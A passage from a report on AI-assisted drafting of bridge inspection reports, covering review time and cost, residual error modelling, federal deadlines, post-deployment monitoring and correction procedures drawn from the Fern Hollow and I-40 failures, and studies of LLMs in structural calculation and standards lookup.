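Both figures are probably too low for the invented bridge. More than half of the Delaware bridges had decks smaller than 1,600 square feet, and these were all culverts or short concrete slabs. The invented bridge has 1,200 feet of girder in five lines, so it is 240 feet long. If it is 40 feet wide, its deck covers 9,600 square feet. The five Delaware bridges with decks over 4,800 square feet took an average of 350 minutes each, excluding driving.

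In a notice republished by Justia (2024), FHWA estimates an average of eight hours per bridge inspection, plus 25 minutes for element-level data. This is roughly consistent with the Delaware figures, which leave out the time of the junior inspector on each team. The Kercher Group's *Bridge Inspection Final Report* (2021), written for Ohio's state auditor, gives the cost of a typical routine inspection as \$800 to \$1,200. The estimate came from Ohio's transportation department in 2020, and the consultants found it consistent with their own experience and with what other states told them.

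Dividing Ohio's cost by FHWA's eight hours gives \$100 to \$150 an hour. The calculations below use \$120 an hour, or \$2 a minute. At that rate, writing the report costs \$166 to \$334 per bridge, which is the most a drafting system could save even if nobody had to check its work.

The realistic saving is smaller. Masoud and colleagues classed only 15.2% of the observed time, or about 38 minutes per bridge, as report writing that added value to the finished report. That figure excludes work on backlogged reports and work done at home, so the actual writing time was higher. The rest of the writing stage included 520 minutes of non-work conversation and internet browsing across the 14 days, which faster drafting would not remove. Some of the best savings may come from tasks other than writing, such as sorting photographs. Inspectors wrote the order of their photographs in a notebook, copied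 the files to a computer and matched each picture to a part of the bridge. Software could do much of that if the inspector tagged each photograph on site.

### Whether drafting saves time after review

For the invented bridge, suppose the team leader spends a minute on each of the 25 high-risk statements, 15 seconds on each of the other 95, and 20 seconds checking each photograph for anything the draft omits. The review then takes about 69 minutes. AI drafting would save 98 minutes if the report normally takes 167 minutes to write, but only 14 minutes if it takes 83. These review times are guesses. They also exclude the quality control review, which the agency needs with or without AI but which may take longer under the procedure described earlier.

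InspectMind's advertised saving of 80% would cut 167 minutes to 33, leaving 17 seconds per statement and no time to look through the photographs. Such a saving may be possible when the software only tidies dictated notes. When the draft is written partly from photographs, a saving that large would probably mean that nobody had checked the draft properly.

No study seems to have timed engineers with and without AI-drafted inspection reports, so the nearest evidence again comes from medicine. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. In a separate comparison, the software drafted the note for a 15-minute consultation in about a minute. Most before-and-after studies found that clinicians spent less time writing once they adopted such software, but few had a control group. A trial that compared two products with usual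 care found modest changes, and only one product did better than usual care. Several studies also found that notes became longer, which gives the next reader more to check.

The results for image-based reports are mixed too. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. In one study of brain scans, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but AI drafting of the report's conclusions increased editing time. Drafting may therefore save time on descriptions but add time on judgements, which for a bridge would include the ratings and recommended repairs.

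*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that their workload had fallen. A 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations, reported by Patient Care, found that drafts could add editing work in some cases. An agency should therefore time its reviewers rather than ask them whether the software helps, and should count phone calls and return visits as well as editing.

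The most encouraging result comes from a task with much simpler documents. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese programme that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements. The programme received about 80,000 applications, averaging 11 documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items per application. An LLM read details such as the amount on an invoice, and software compared them with what the applicant had entered. If they matched, the reviewer could move on; otherwise, the software flagged the item for a manual check.

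On 200 test samples, about 76% of the field checks didn't need a person, and 88% of the outputs were accurate. Most of the remaining errors were minor or easy to spot. But reviewers' productivity rose by only 20.1%, so each application took about 17% less time. If the skipped checks took no time, all the field checks would have made up only about 22% of the original work. The checks may already have been quick, or reviewers may have kept looking at items the software had cleared. An agency shouldn't expect its review time to fall in proportion to the share of checks it automates.

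The productivity figure also comes from a before-and-after comparison, so reviewers' growing experience could explain part of the gain. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which is some evidence that faster review did not make decisions worse, though applicants have no reason to appeal errors in their favour. Some experienced reviewers estimated savings of up to 40%, while others lost confidence in the software after seeing errors, even though these were mostly minor or false alarms.

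In a second programme, the model summarised business applications of more than 50 pages. Summaries that reviewers wrote without AI had an average similarity to the model's of 0.77, where 1 is the closest match. When reviewers could see the model's summaries, the similarity was 0.99. Marques and colleagues see this as better alignment and more standardised evaluation. It could equally mean that reviewers accepted the AI's text almost unchanged, and the score doesn't measure whether that text was right.

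The reimbursement system resembles the part of a bridge review that compares the draft with written measurements. Software can confirm that "3/8 inch" appears in both the inspector's form and the draft, but it can't verify a statement about a crack this way, because the evidence is a photograph that someone has to interpret. The 76% figure is therefore most relevant to statements that come from structured notes.

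### How many errors remain

The time spent on review matters because of the errors it removes. If a draft has $N$ statements and a share $p$ of them are false, the average number of false statements left after an automatic check and one reviewer is

$$R = N\,p\,(1-a)(1-c)$$

where $a$ is the automatic catch rate and $c$ the reviewer's. With 120 statements and an error rate of 3%, the draft starts with 3.6 false statements. Software that catches half of them leaves 1.8. A reviewer who catches 35% of those leaves about 1.2, and one who catches 80% leaves about 0.4. The two reviewers' rates are close to the lowest and highest measured in the medical studies of drafted text described earlier.

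The 3% error rate is an assumption. O'Kane and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences in AI-written clinical notes, and a draft that also interprets photographs could easily have more errors. Halving either the error rate or the share of errors that the software misses halves $R$. The software would have to catch about 85% of errors, instead of half, for the weaker reviewer to leave as few errors as the stronger one.

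If errors occur independently, about 69% of reports would still contain at least one false statement at an average of 1.2 per report. At an average of 0.4, the share would be about 30%.

As with two human reviewers, the formula assumes that misses are independent, which is probably too optimistic. The software and the reviewer might both catch two rusted lengths that don't add up, and both might miss that a reported crack isn't real because the photograph shows a dark line. So $c$ should be the reviewer's catch rate on errors the software has missed.

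A reviewer who catches 80% of all errors in unchecked drafts might catch every error that the software also catches but only 60% of the others. The average is still 80%, but after the software's check this reviewer leaves 0.72 errors, instead of the 0.36 left by catching 80% of the errors the software misses. In the worst case, a weaker reviewer catches only errors that the software has already removed, so their review adds nothing.

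| Reviewer's catch rate on unchecked drafts | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left with some overlap | Errors left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The middle case assumes that the weaker reviewer catches 20% of the errors the software missed and the stronger one catches 70%. An agency can measure these rates instead of guessing, using only drafts that have passed the automatic checks. Seeded errors should be kinds the software tends to miss, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

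Omissions need a separate calculation. O'Kane and colleagues cite an omission rate of 3.45% of sentences in consultation transcripts. If a drafting system omitted the same share of the invented bridge's 15 tagged defects, it would leave out about 0.5 defects per report before any checks. This rate may not apply to defects, but it shows that an agency could nearly eliminate false statements and still have a serious problem with omissions.

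### When deeper review pays

The cost of review and the expected cost of the remaining errors add up to

$$C = h\,t + R\,L$$

where $h$ is the reviewer's hourly cost, $t$ the hours spent and $L$ the average cost of an error that stays in the report. Extra review pays when it costs less than the errors it prevents:

$$h\,\Delta t < L\,\Delta R \quad\Rightarrow\quad L > \frac{h\,\Delta t}{\Delta R}$$

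Here $\Delta t$ is the extra time and $\Delta R$ is the reduction in remaining errors. Suppose one more hour of review costs \$120 and raises the catch rate from 35% to 80%. It prevents 0.81 errors, so it pays for itself if the average remaining error costs more than about \$150. If the hour raises the catch rate only to 45%, it prevents 0.18 errors, and the break-even cost per error rises to about \$670. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, so an agency shouldn't assume that a longer review will be much better. An hour spent searching specifically for omissions, or comparing high-risk statements with their photographs, is probably worth more than an hour of rereading.

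Most errors cost almost nothing, such as a misspelt street name that might waste a minute, but a few could send two people back to the bridge. In Delaware, driving took about 83 minutes per working day, so a return trip with half an hour on site would cost roughly \$450 for two people. If one in three remaining errors caused such a trip, those trips alone would bring the average cost per remaining error to \$150.

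At the other extreme, an error could hide damage until the bridge needs replacing. FHWA's *Bridge Replacement Unit Costs 2025* gives a national average of \$393 per square foot for bridges on the National Highway System. At that price, replacing the invented bridge's 9,600 square feet would cost about \$3.8 million, not counting detours, injuries or deaths. An error with a 1 in 25,000 chance of causing that loss has an expected cost of about \$150, so rare, severe errors can make up most of the total expected cost. But nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably, so this calculation can't prove that an extra hour of review is worthwhile on every bridge.

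It is therefore better to apply the formula to individual statements. If 3% are false and the software catches half, 1.5% of the statements the reviewer sees are false (slightly more if the software deletes the errors it catches). A one-minute check that catches 80% of these errors costs \$2 and is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about \$170. An error in the thickness of girder 4's web would easily cost more than that, because an engineer may use the figure to calculate how much weight the bridge can carry. If an error in the street name would cost \$5, the name is worth about two seconds of checking.

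An extra hour of review per report can still be affordable across a whole state. Delaware would produce about 437 routine reports a year if it inspected each bridge every two years. Adding an hour to each would cost roughly \$52,000 a year and, if the larger improvement in catch rate is realistic, prevent about 350 errors. A state with less money could limit the extra hour to bridges in poor condition, reports with major rating changes, and drafts that rely heavily on photographs.

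### Matching review to urgency

Federal deadlines allow plenty of time to review a routine report but very little to act on a critical finding. The table combines the rules in the eCFR with the inventory deadline in *National Bridge Inspection Program (NBIP) Metrics* (2026), FHWA's guidance for checking whether states comply.

| Event | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge meets the state's criteria for closure, or can carry less than 3 tons | Close it | Immediately |
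| A critical finding on the National Highway System closes all or part of a bridge, or involves a rating of 3 or less for a steel member whose failure could bring the bridge down | Notify FHWA | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Any critical finding remains unresolved | Send FHWA a written status report | Monthly, or on request |
| A change in condition warrants a new load rating | Recalculate the load the bridge can safely carry | As soon as practical, and within 3 months |
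| The load rating shows that the bridge needs a weight limit | Post the limit | As soon as possible, and within 30 days |
| The team completes the fieldwork for an inspection | Update the state's inventory | Within 3 months after the month in which fieldwork ends |

If the team finishes at the hypothetical bridge on June 10, the state has until the end of September to update its inventory. Saving an hour or two on the draft does little to help the state meet that deadline. A full review can wait several days for the right person, although the agency should not leave it until September. The web thickness needs checking sooner, because the lost steel may require a new load rating and an engineer should not start that calculation from an unchecked number.

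The 24 hours for a critical finding start when it is discovered, not when the report is completed, so a possible critical finding should bypass the drafting queue. An Ohio procedure published by CCAO, the state's association of county commissioners, has the team leader call the responsible programme manager while still at the bridge. The completed report follows within two weeks. This is a sensible model for AI-assisted inspections too, because the caller has seen the defect and doesn't need a polished description of it.

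Fast AI is more useful for critical findings than for routine reporting, because it can mark a possible crack before the team leaves the bridge. If the software runs later, it should send the photograph to a named engineer, with a phone call if the engineer doesn't respond within a few minutes. An older FHWA review found that only four of the 12 states it covered had automated notification of critical findings, so some agencies may have to build this step.

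Urgent alerts also need a human check because false ones waste staff time. In the notice on Justia, FHWA estimates an average of 40 hours for reporting critical findings. If that applies to each finding, a false alarm that went through the whole process would cost \$4,800 at the rate used here. A quick call to the team leader can prevent some of that work. If the call doesn't settle whether the alert is false, the agency should restrict traffic as described earlier.

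Meeting the federal standards for routine data is weak evidence that the review was good enough. FHWA considers a state compliant on data quality if at least 95% of sampled inventory items are correctly assigned and within acceptable tolerances. Output from a drafting system that got 3% of those items wrong could pass with no human review, even if one of the errors was the superstructure rating.

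## Monitoring and correction after use begins

A state can meet the federal inspection standards and still miss a serious defect. The Arkansas Department of Transportation's *2021 Annual Report* describes the department's bridge inspection programme as always compliant with federal requirements, even though its inspectors had overlooked a fracture in a bridge over the Mississippi. FHWA rated Pennsylvania's quality control and quality assurance compliant in every review year from 2018 to 2023, a period in which a Pittsburgh bridge collapsed. Neither failure involved AI. But an AI system that drafts from old reports could preserve the same kinds of error, so an agency needs ways to find them after the reports are finished.

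### Errors that survived repeated inspections

The Fern Hollow Bridge fell about 100 feet into a Pittsburgh park on January 28, 2022, with a bus and four other vehicles on it. Two people suffered serious injuries, and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024), traces the collapse to a badly corroded steel plate near the foot of one leg. Clogged drains had let water run down the legs for years.

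Inspectors knew about the corrosion in that leg, having recorded a 2-by-4-inch hole in 2005 and holes of up to 12 by 12 inches in 2021. From 2007 onwards, they recommended repairs to the legs in every report except the 2014 one, but the city never made them. Inspectors had given the repairs priority 2, which allowed 24 months. Pennsylvania's tracking system produced reports only on priorities 0 and 1, and a state engineer told investigators that the other items "fall off of any type of report". The city did complete the priority 0 and 1 items.

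Other errors persisted because people relied on earlier documents. A diagram first included in the 2011 report to show inspectors which members could bring the bridge down if they failed left out the legs. The engineer who signed an updated version in 2016 thought the legs were only in compression. The NTSB concludes that listing the legs correctly would probably have raised the repairs to priority 0, which allows seven days to act.

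The 2014 calculation of how much weight the bridge could carry assumed 3 inches of asphalt, but the real layer was nearly twice as thick. The calculation also treated the lost steel as if it were spread over the whole leg and overestimated the leg's resistance to buckling. Correcting all three errors would have cut the load limit to less than 3 tons and required the city to close the bridge.

Software with fixed rules could have flagged two problems. Inspectors described the legs as "poor to critical" but rated the superstructure 4; FHWA later judged that a 3 or a 2 would have been more appropriate. From 2019, inspectors also put all four legs in the worst element category, which calls for a structural review, but investigators found no evidence of one. Flagging these problems would not have ensured repairs. The investigators thought even accurate measurements of the remaining steel were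 unlikely to have changed the city's response.

Inspectors did not report a crack in the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis. On May 11, 2021, an engineer inspecting the cables noticed by chance that a main girder had partly fractured, and the bridge closed until August. In *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021) identified the crack in drone video from May 2019, and a kayaker's photograph from 2016 appears to show it too. They also found that a 1982 ultrasonic test had classed a small flaw in the same weld as slag, a harmless-sounding residue from welding. They cut that spot open and found a shallow crack, but the fracture had started at a larger crack nearer the bottom of the girder.

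ARDOT (2021) confirmed within three days of the closure that the 2019 video existed. According to Frisbee (2021), the footage came from an inspection of the cables, which may explain why nobody noticed the damaged girder. This is a good reason to run image software on every photograph and video, including those taken for another purpose.

Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* summarises the state's own investigation, which concluded that the crack had been visible since at least 2016. One inspector was responsible for that part of the bridge in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. The 2018 inspector had never inspected it before. If five inspectors had worked independently, each with the 65% average catch rate from the Purdue study, the chance that all five would miss a crack is

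$$0.35^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The comparison is rough because the Purdue cracks were different, but it shows that five inspections provide little protection if the same person makes the same mistake in four of them. Running the same model on similar photographs every year could have the same weakness.

### What to record for each report

Arkansas's inspection reports didn't clearly show who had inspected which part of the bridge or when, according to the state investigation quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The computer system recorded a rotation of lead inspectors, but the same person kept inspecting the same spans. A log is therefore useful only if it records what people actually did. For an AI-drafted report, software can collect most of this information automatically.

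| Record | What to keep | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every note, photograph and retrieved document sent to the model | Did the model receive the photograph of girder 4? |
| Versions | The exact model, prompt, document collection and automatic checks | Which other reports came from the same setup? |
| Draft | The text before anyone edited it | Did the model or a person introduce the error? |
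| Edits | Each change, with its time and the reason for any factual correction | Did the reviewer correct the false statement and later restore it? |
| Reviewer | The person who checked each part | Who confirmed the web thickness? |
| Time spent | Active time on each part, and the evidence opened | Did the reviewer look at the photograph? |
| Final text | The signed report and every later amendment | What information did other people use? |

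Without the original draft, it can be impossible to establish how an error arose. Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to the consultancy Accenture. Accenture blamed human error for the mistakes in one paper, a report on agriculture, and said it had found no evidence that AI caused them. The other two papers weren't official Accenture publications. A saved draft and edit history could quickly settle such a dispute, but an AI detector can't, because people also invent and miscopy citations.

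The time record doesn't reliably show how carefully someone reviewed a report, because a reviewer may leave a photograph open while answering the phone, and a quick reviewer may know the bridge well. It is better evidence that a check didn't happen. For example, if nobody opened any photograph of girder 2, nobody used those photographs to check its weld.

### What a low number of edits means

If reviewers used to correct three factual errors per draft and now correct one, the drafts may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. The edit count would be the same in both cases.

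A blind re-review can estimate how many errors remain in signed reports. The agency picks signed reports at random and gives each one to a qualified person who had no part in it. The re-reviewer compares the final text with the field record, without seeing the first reviewer's name, the draft or the edits. The re-reviewer will also miss errors, so the agency has to divide the error count by the fraction of errors that the re-reviewer catches.

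For example, suppose the original reviewers corrected a total of 20 errors in 20 reports. Tests with seeded errors suggest that the re-reviewers catch 65% of errors. The table shows two possible results.

| | Good drafts | Inattentive review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the original reviewers corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Errors found in the blind re-review | 3 | 26 |
| Estimated errors left in the signed reports | 5 | 40 |
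| Original reviewers' estimated catch rate | 80% | 33% |

The sample should include some reports written without AI. Otherwise, the agency could blame the drafting system for errors its inspectors have always made. The sample should also include extra reports on bridges in poor condition, which the agency should analyse separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate.

Some re-reviews should include a visit to the bridge. A reviewer who checks only the field record can't discover that the asphalt is twice as thick as the notes state, or that the inspectors missed a crack. After the Fern Hollow collapse, Pennsylvania changed its quality assurance manual so that difficult access is no longer a reason to leave a bridge out of the sample.

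Even a small sample can reveal a serious problem. For one of its annual reviews of Pennsylvania, FHWA examined the files of 19 bridges and found that seven (37%) had load ratings that were inaccurate, used invalid assumptions or lacked important documentation. If the sample was random, the 95% interval is wide, about 16% to 62%, but even its low end is well above any acceptable rate. FHWA also knew of reviewers elsewhere in the state who had accepted low-quality inspections, so the existence of a review step was poor evidence that it worked.

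### Estimating the remaining errors from seeded ones

Seeded errors can help keep reviewers attentive, but they also measure how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose the agency puts 40 known errors into a set of drafts and the reviewers correct 26. Their catch rate is

$$\hat c = \frac{26}{40} = 65\%$$

with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. In the same drafts, the reviewers also corrected 13 real errors. If they caught real errors at the same rate, the original number of real errors was about

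$$\hat N = \frac{13}{0.65} = 20$$

so about seven remained. The software removes the 14 seeded errors that the reviewers missed, but nobody knows where the seven real ones are.

The estimate is very uncertain. A catch rate of 78% would imply about four remaining errors, and 50% would imply 13. The count of 13 corrected errors also varies by chance. A reasonable 95% range for the remaining errors, allowing for both sources of uncertainty, is about 1 to 17. The agency should therefore combine several months of results before deciding that one quarter was better than another.

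The method assumes that seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers catch 65% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, the drafts originally contained about 32 real errors and 19 or 20 remain. This could easily happen if the agency seeds obvious mistakes, such as a pier that doesn't exist. Errors found in blind re-reviews make better seeds because a reviewer had already missed them. An agency that used only those would probably overestimate the number remaining, so it should also use errors that reviewers caught.

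The mix of errors matters too. Suppose the 40 seeded errors consist of 20 wrong numbers, of which reviewers catch 17, and 20 omissions, of which they catch nine. The overall rate is still 65%. But if three of the 13 real errors they corrected were wrong numbers and ten were omissions, the better estimate is

$$\frac{3}{0.85} + \frac{10}{0.45} \approx 26$$

About 13 errors would then remain instead of seven, and nearly all of them would be omissions. The agency should calculate the rates separately for each type of error once it has enough data.

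### Detecting a rising error rate

The drafting system can also get worse over time. New inspectors may dictate notes differently, or the agency may start using the system on bridges that weren't in the trial. Setting a limit on the number of serious errors in each batch of reports is a crude way to detect a decline. If reviewers normally find and correct two serious errors in a batch of ten drafts, they will find five or more by chance in about one batch in 19. In Delaware, which has about 437 routine reports a year, an alarm set at five errors would go off falsely roughly twice a year. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but could miss a steady rise from two errors per batch to four.

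A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small increases. After each batch, software calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

where $x_t$ is the number of serious errors in batch $t$ and $k$ is an allowance for normal variation. Setting $k$ to 3, halfway between the normal two errors and the four that the agency wants to detect, works well here. The total rises after a bad batch and falls after a good one, but never below zero. The agency investigates when it reaches 5.

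| Batch of ten reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors corrected | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The last four batches in the table together suggest a change, although no single batch is extraordinary. If errors occur independently at the normal rate, these settings give a false alarm about once every 190 batches, or roughly every four years in Delaware. If the error rate doubles, the alarm comes after about five batches on average, or around six weeks. Errors that cluster in the same report would cause more false alarms, so the agency should test its limit on past data.

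An alarm may go off because the latest batch contains older bridges, even if the model has not got worse. Missing a real decline in the model is more dangerous than a false alarm. If drafts contain twice as many errors but reviewers catch half as large a share, the number of corrections stays the same and the chart remains flat. The agency therefore needs a separate chart for the catch rate on seeded errors, and should also look at the blind re-reviews.

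### Retesting after every model update

A model update can suddenly change the error rate, so the agency should test each new version before anyone uses it. Maiorano gives a worked example of release rules for a marketing assistant. A new version passed only if it met all five targets, for measures such as successful answers and citation of evidence. The system rejected any version that scored below 70% of any target, and a person decided on the rest.

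Those targets would be too loose for bridge reports. The assistant normally cited evidence in 88% to 95% of the answers that needed it, but the target was 80% and automatic rejection began below 56%, so a version could become noticeably worse and still pass. That margin may be reasonable for marketing, where a missing source is unlikely to injure anyone. An agency should compare each new version with the current one and set a much stricter limit for omitted defects.

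The comparison needs a fixed set of field records with reference answers. Maiorano's question bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and the success rate fell as the questions became harder. A falling score on a changing test doesn't show whether the system has got worse. The agency can keep one set unchanged and add newly discovered errors to another. It should also withhold part of the fixed set from the people who write the prompts, who might otherwise tune the system to those bridges.

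The total score can hide important changes. If the old version handles 190 of 200 test cases correctly and the new one handles 192, the new version might have fixed nine failures and introduced seven. Someone should read all seven, and the agency should keep the old version if any of them omits a critical finding.

The same procedure should apply to changes in the prompt, document collection or image software. If a supplier runs the model, the contract should fix the version and require notice before it changes. Running 20 of the test cases every week would help detect an unannounced change. The agency should re-review more reports after an update, because a better model's remaining errors may be harder for people to spot.

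### When to suspend use

The agency should suspend the drafting system immediately if a signed report omits a critical finding that was in the field record. It should also suspend the system if staff can't find another convincing explanation for a CUSUM alarm within a week, if the system sends reports without complete logs, or if someone changes the model without testing it.

An agency that sets a minimum for the share of errors reviewers catch should allow for uncertainty in the measured rate. Suppose the minimum is 60%. If reviewers catch 26 of 40 errors (65%), the agency should collect more data, because the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 50%. If they catch only 16 of 40, the whole interval, about 26% to 55%, is below the minimum, and the agency should stop using AI drafts until it has fixed the review process. Replacing the model may not help if reviewers miss errors because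 they have too many reports to review.

An agency can suspend only the part of the system that failed. If the system starts misreading photographs, inspectors can still use it to tidy dictated notes. If the agency suspends the whole system, inspectors can go back to the old report template.

Any team leader or reviewer should be able to suspend use of the drafting system, but only a named engineer who has seen the test results should be able to restart it. In Arkansas, employees had reported concerns about the inspector who missed the I-40 crack, but managers did not act adequately on them. The state's investigation found that team members didn't feel they had the authority or support to question a lead inspector. Staff may be equally reluctant to challenge an expensive drafting system that their managers chose.

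### Correcting one report

Suppose a blind re-review finds an error in the report on the invented bridge four months after the agency issued it. The team leader had recorded a superstructure rating of 5, but the drafting system copied a 6 from the previous inspection. Nobody noticed, and the 6 went into the inventory. Because all three components then appeared to be rated 6 or above, the agency extended the inspection interval from two years to four.

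The agency first checks whether the error creates an immediate danger. The team leader confirms from the field record that the girder corrosion is not a critical finding, so the bridge can stay open. An engineer also checks that the load calculation used the correct web thickness.

The agency must then withdraw or amend the report. Withdrawal makes sense when so much is wrong that nobody can rely on the rest. *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consultancy KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations disputed its claims about them. GPTZero attributed the errors to AI hallucinations. In the bridge report, only one rating and its explanation are wrong, so an amendment is enough. The responsible engineer approves the new version. The agency keeps the old version for its records but marks every page as superseded.

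The correction notice should state exactly what was wrong, as the Australian government's experience in 2025 shows. Deloitte reviewed a welfare compliance system for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, and the government published the report. Newsday (2025) reported that the report cited nonexistent research papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. According to Information Age's *Deloitte to refund government over AI errors*, the firm acknowledged using generative AI and agreed to refund part of its roughly AU\$440,000 fee.

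Chris Rudge, an outside academic, found problems in DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) and alerted the media. Emails released by DEWR include a journalist's enquiry about the suspicious references. The corrected report is dated September 26, 12 weeks after the original. Its online notice describes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Readers could not tell from this that the original contained an invented court quotation. For the bridge, a better notice would be, "The superstructure rating is 5, not 6. The earlier report copied the rating from the previous inspection. The next routine inspection is due in two years, not four."

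Next, the agency changes the inventory entry to 5 and restores the two-year interval. It also corrects any copy already sent to FHWA and recalculates totals that used the wrong rating. A check of the bridge's overall condition wouldn't have revealed this mistake, because a bridge counts as fair whether its lowest rating is 5 or 6.

The agency then warns everyone who may have acted on the wrong rating. On this bridge, that includes the person who schedules inspections, the maintenance planner who postponed painting girder 4, and the engineer responsible for load ratings. Sending an email isn't enough, and the correction should stay open until each person has confirmed what they did with the old rating and what they have changed. Report after report recommended repairs to the Fern Hollow Bridge, but the state's tracking system did not show that the repairs were overdue.

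The same fault may exist in other reports. In minutes, software can use the log to find every report that used the same model, prompt and document collection, and compare the ratings in all of them with the ones team leaders recorded.

Both bridge investigations led to checks of other bridges. NTSB and FHWA examined ten other Pennsylvania bridges with designs like Fern Hollow's and found that the plan for the Murray Avenue Bridge had also left out legs that needed close inspection. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *9 spans under now-fired inspector getting review* reported a review of the nine high-risk bridges that the dismissed inspector had overseen. Ultrasonic tests of more than 500 welds on the I-40 bridge itself found no new cracks but some possible weak spots, which contractors strengthened with 17 steel plates.

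The agency also has to correct the drafting system. A fixed rule that blocks any rating different from the team leader's is much more reliable than adding "Do not copy old ratings" to the prompt, because the model might still copy them. The agency adds this bridge to its tests, confirms that the new rule catches the error, and reruns the fixed test set in case the change has caused another problem.

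Finally, the agency must keep the incorrect superstructure rating of 6 out of the next inspection's draft. The drafting system may retrieve old reports, so besides correcting the published file, someone has to remove the superseded text from the document collection, along with any stored summaries or search entries made from it. The agency then generates a trial draft from the updated collection. If the 6 reappears as the previous superstructure rating, another copy is still in the system.

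## Design calculations, site inspection and hazard analysis

A reviewer checks a bridge report mostly by comparing its statements with notes, photographs and gauge readings. Other safety-critical documents need different checks. An engineer can recompute a design calculation, and an inspector can look up a requirement in a construction specification. A list of hazards is harder to check because there is no complete list to compare it with.

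### Recomputing a design calculation

An AI model can choose the right method for a calculation and still get the numbers wrong. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested Llama-3.3 70B, an open model, on eight beam problems, running each problem repeatedly and varying the loads and supports. The model seemed to understand the mechanics, but its numbers were too unreliable for engineering. When an AI agent wrote code for the analysis instead, accuracy rose above 99%.

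*Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis* (2025) also had models write code, this time for simple two-dimensional frames. GPT-4o got 100% right, Gemini 1.5 Pro 80% and a third model 85%. Current models would probably do better, but these problems were much easier than analyzing a real bridge. Even 99% accuracy may not be enough. If a load rating needed 50 calculations, each with an independent 1% chance of error, about 40% of load ratings would contain at least one error.

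Keeping the model's text separate from the numbers is safer. The model proposes the inputs, a solver does the calculation, and software copies the results into the report so that the model can't mistype them. The solver needs its own tests. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) reports ten such tests. For simple beams, the solver's results were within 1% of textbook formulas. For a continuous beam, a truss and frames, they were within 2% to 3% of separate models built in ANSYS, a commercial program.

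The researchers then rebuilt eight of the cases in another program, OpenSeesPy, to confirm the reference values. For two trusses, they compared only the stresses, because the deflection depends on how the inner members are arranged. If a detail like this is missing in AI-assisted design, a model might guess it, and the solver would then correctly analyse the wrong structure.

The invented bridge can illustrate this. Suppose each line of girders consists of three separate 80-foot spans, with a gap at each pier, and carries 2 kips per foot (a kip is 1,000 pounds). The largest bending moment in each span is

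$$M = \frac{wL^2}{8} = \frac{2 \times 80^2}{8} = 1{,}600 \text{ kip-feet}$$

where $w$ is the load per foot and $L$ the span. Now suppose the model tells the solver that the girders run continuously across the piers. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Check | Separate spans (correct) | Continuous girder (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the moment | Kip-feet | Kip-feet |
| Total upward force from the supports | 480 kips | 480 kips |
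| Moments if the load is zero | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the moment above a pier | 0 | 1,280 kip-feet |
| Largest moment between supports | 1,600 kip-feet | 1,024 kip-feet |

The wrong model passes the checks on units, zero load and equilibrium, since the supports push up with the same 480 kips that the load pushes down. The mistake shows up in the moment above the pier, which should be zero because the girder stops at a gap there and can't carry bending across it. Without that check, an engineer would underestimate the largest moment between supports by 36%. Simple checks are worth automating because they take almost no effort, but passing them is weak evidence that the model describes the right structure.

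A second engineer should do an independent calculation, using a different program or a hand method, before seeing the first result. The two engineers should agree beforehand on how large a difference they will accept. The second engineer also has to take the inputs from the drawings and the field record. If both engineers copied a web thickness of 1/8 inch from the draft when 3/8 inch remains, they would agree on a shear stress about three times too high. An error that makes the stress too low is more dangerous. Repeating the Fern Hollow Bridge's load calculation with the same underestimate of the asphalt would have produced the same unsafe answer.

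### Looking up a requirement on site

A construction inspector might need to know the required diameter of a safety cable or how often to test the asphalt. Samsami and Sayed (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*, tested whether AI models can answer such questions. They wrote 70 questions, ten from each of seven documents published by Connecticut's transportation department, FHWA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Three fairly small models answered the questions with no documents, with five retrieved passages, and with the full document.

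Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the averages. The last column shows the share of answers with an accuracy score of 1 or 2, which Samsami and Sayed consider factually unacceptable.

| Model | No documents | Retrieved passages | Full document | Unacceptable with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.64 | 4.12 | 4.42 | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.74 | 4.17 | 4.45 | 10% |
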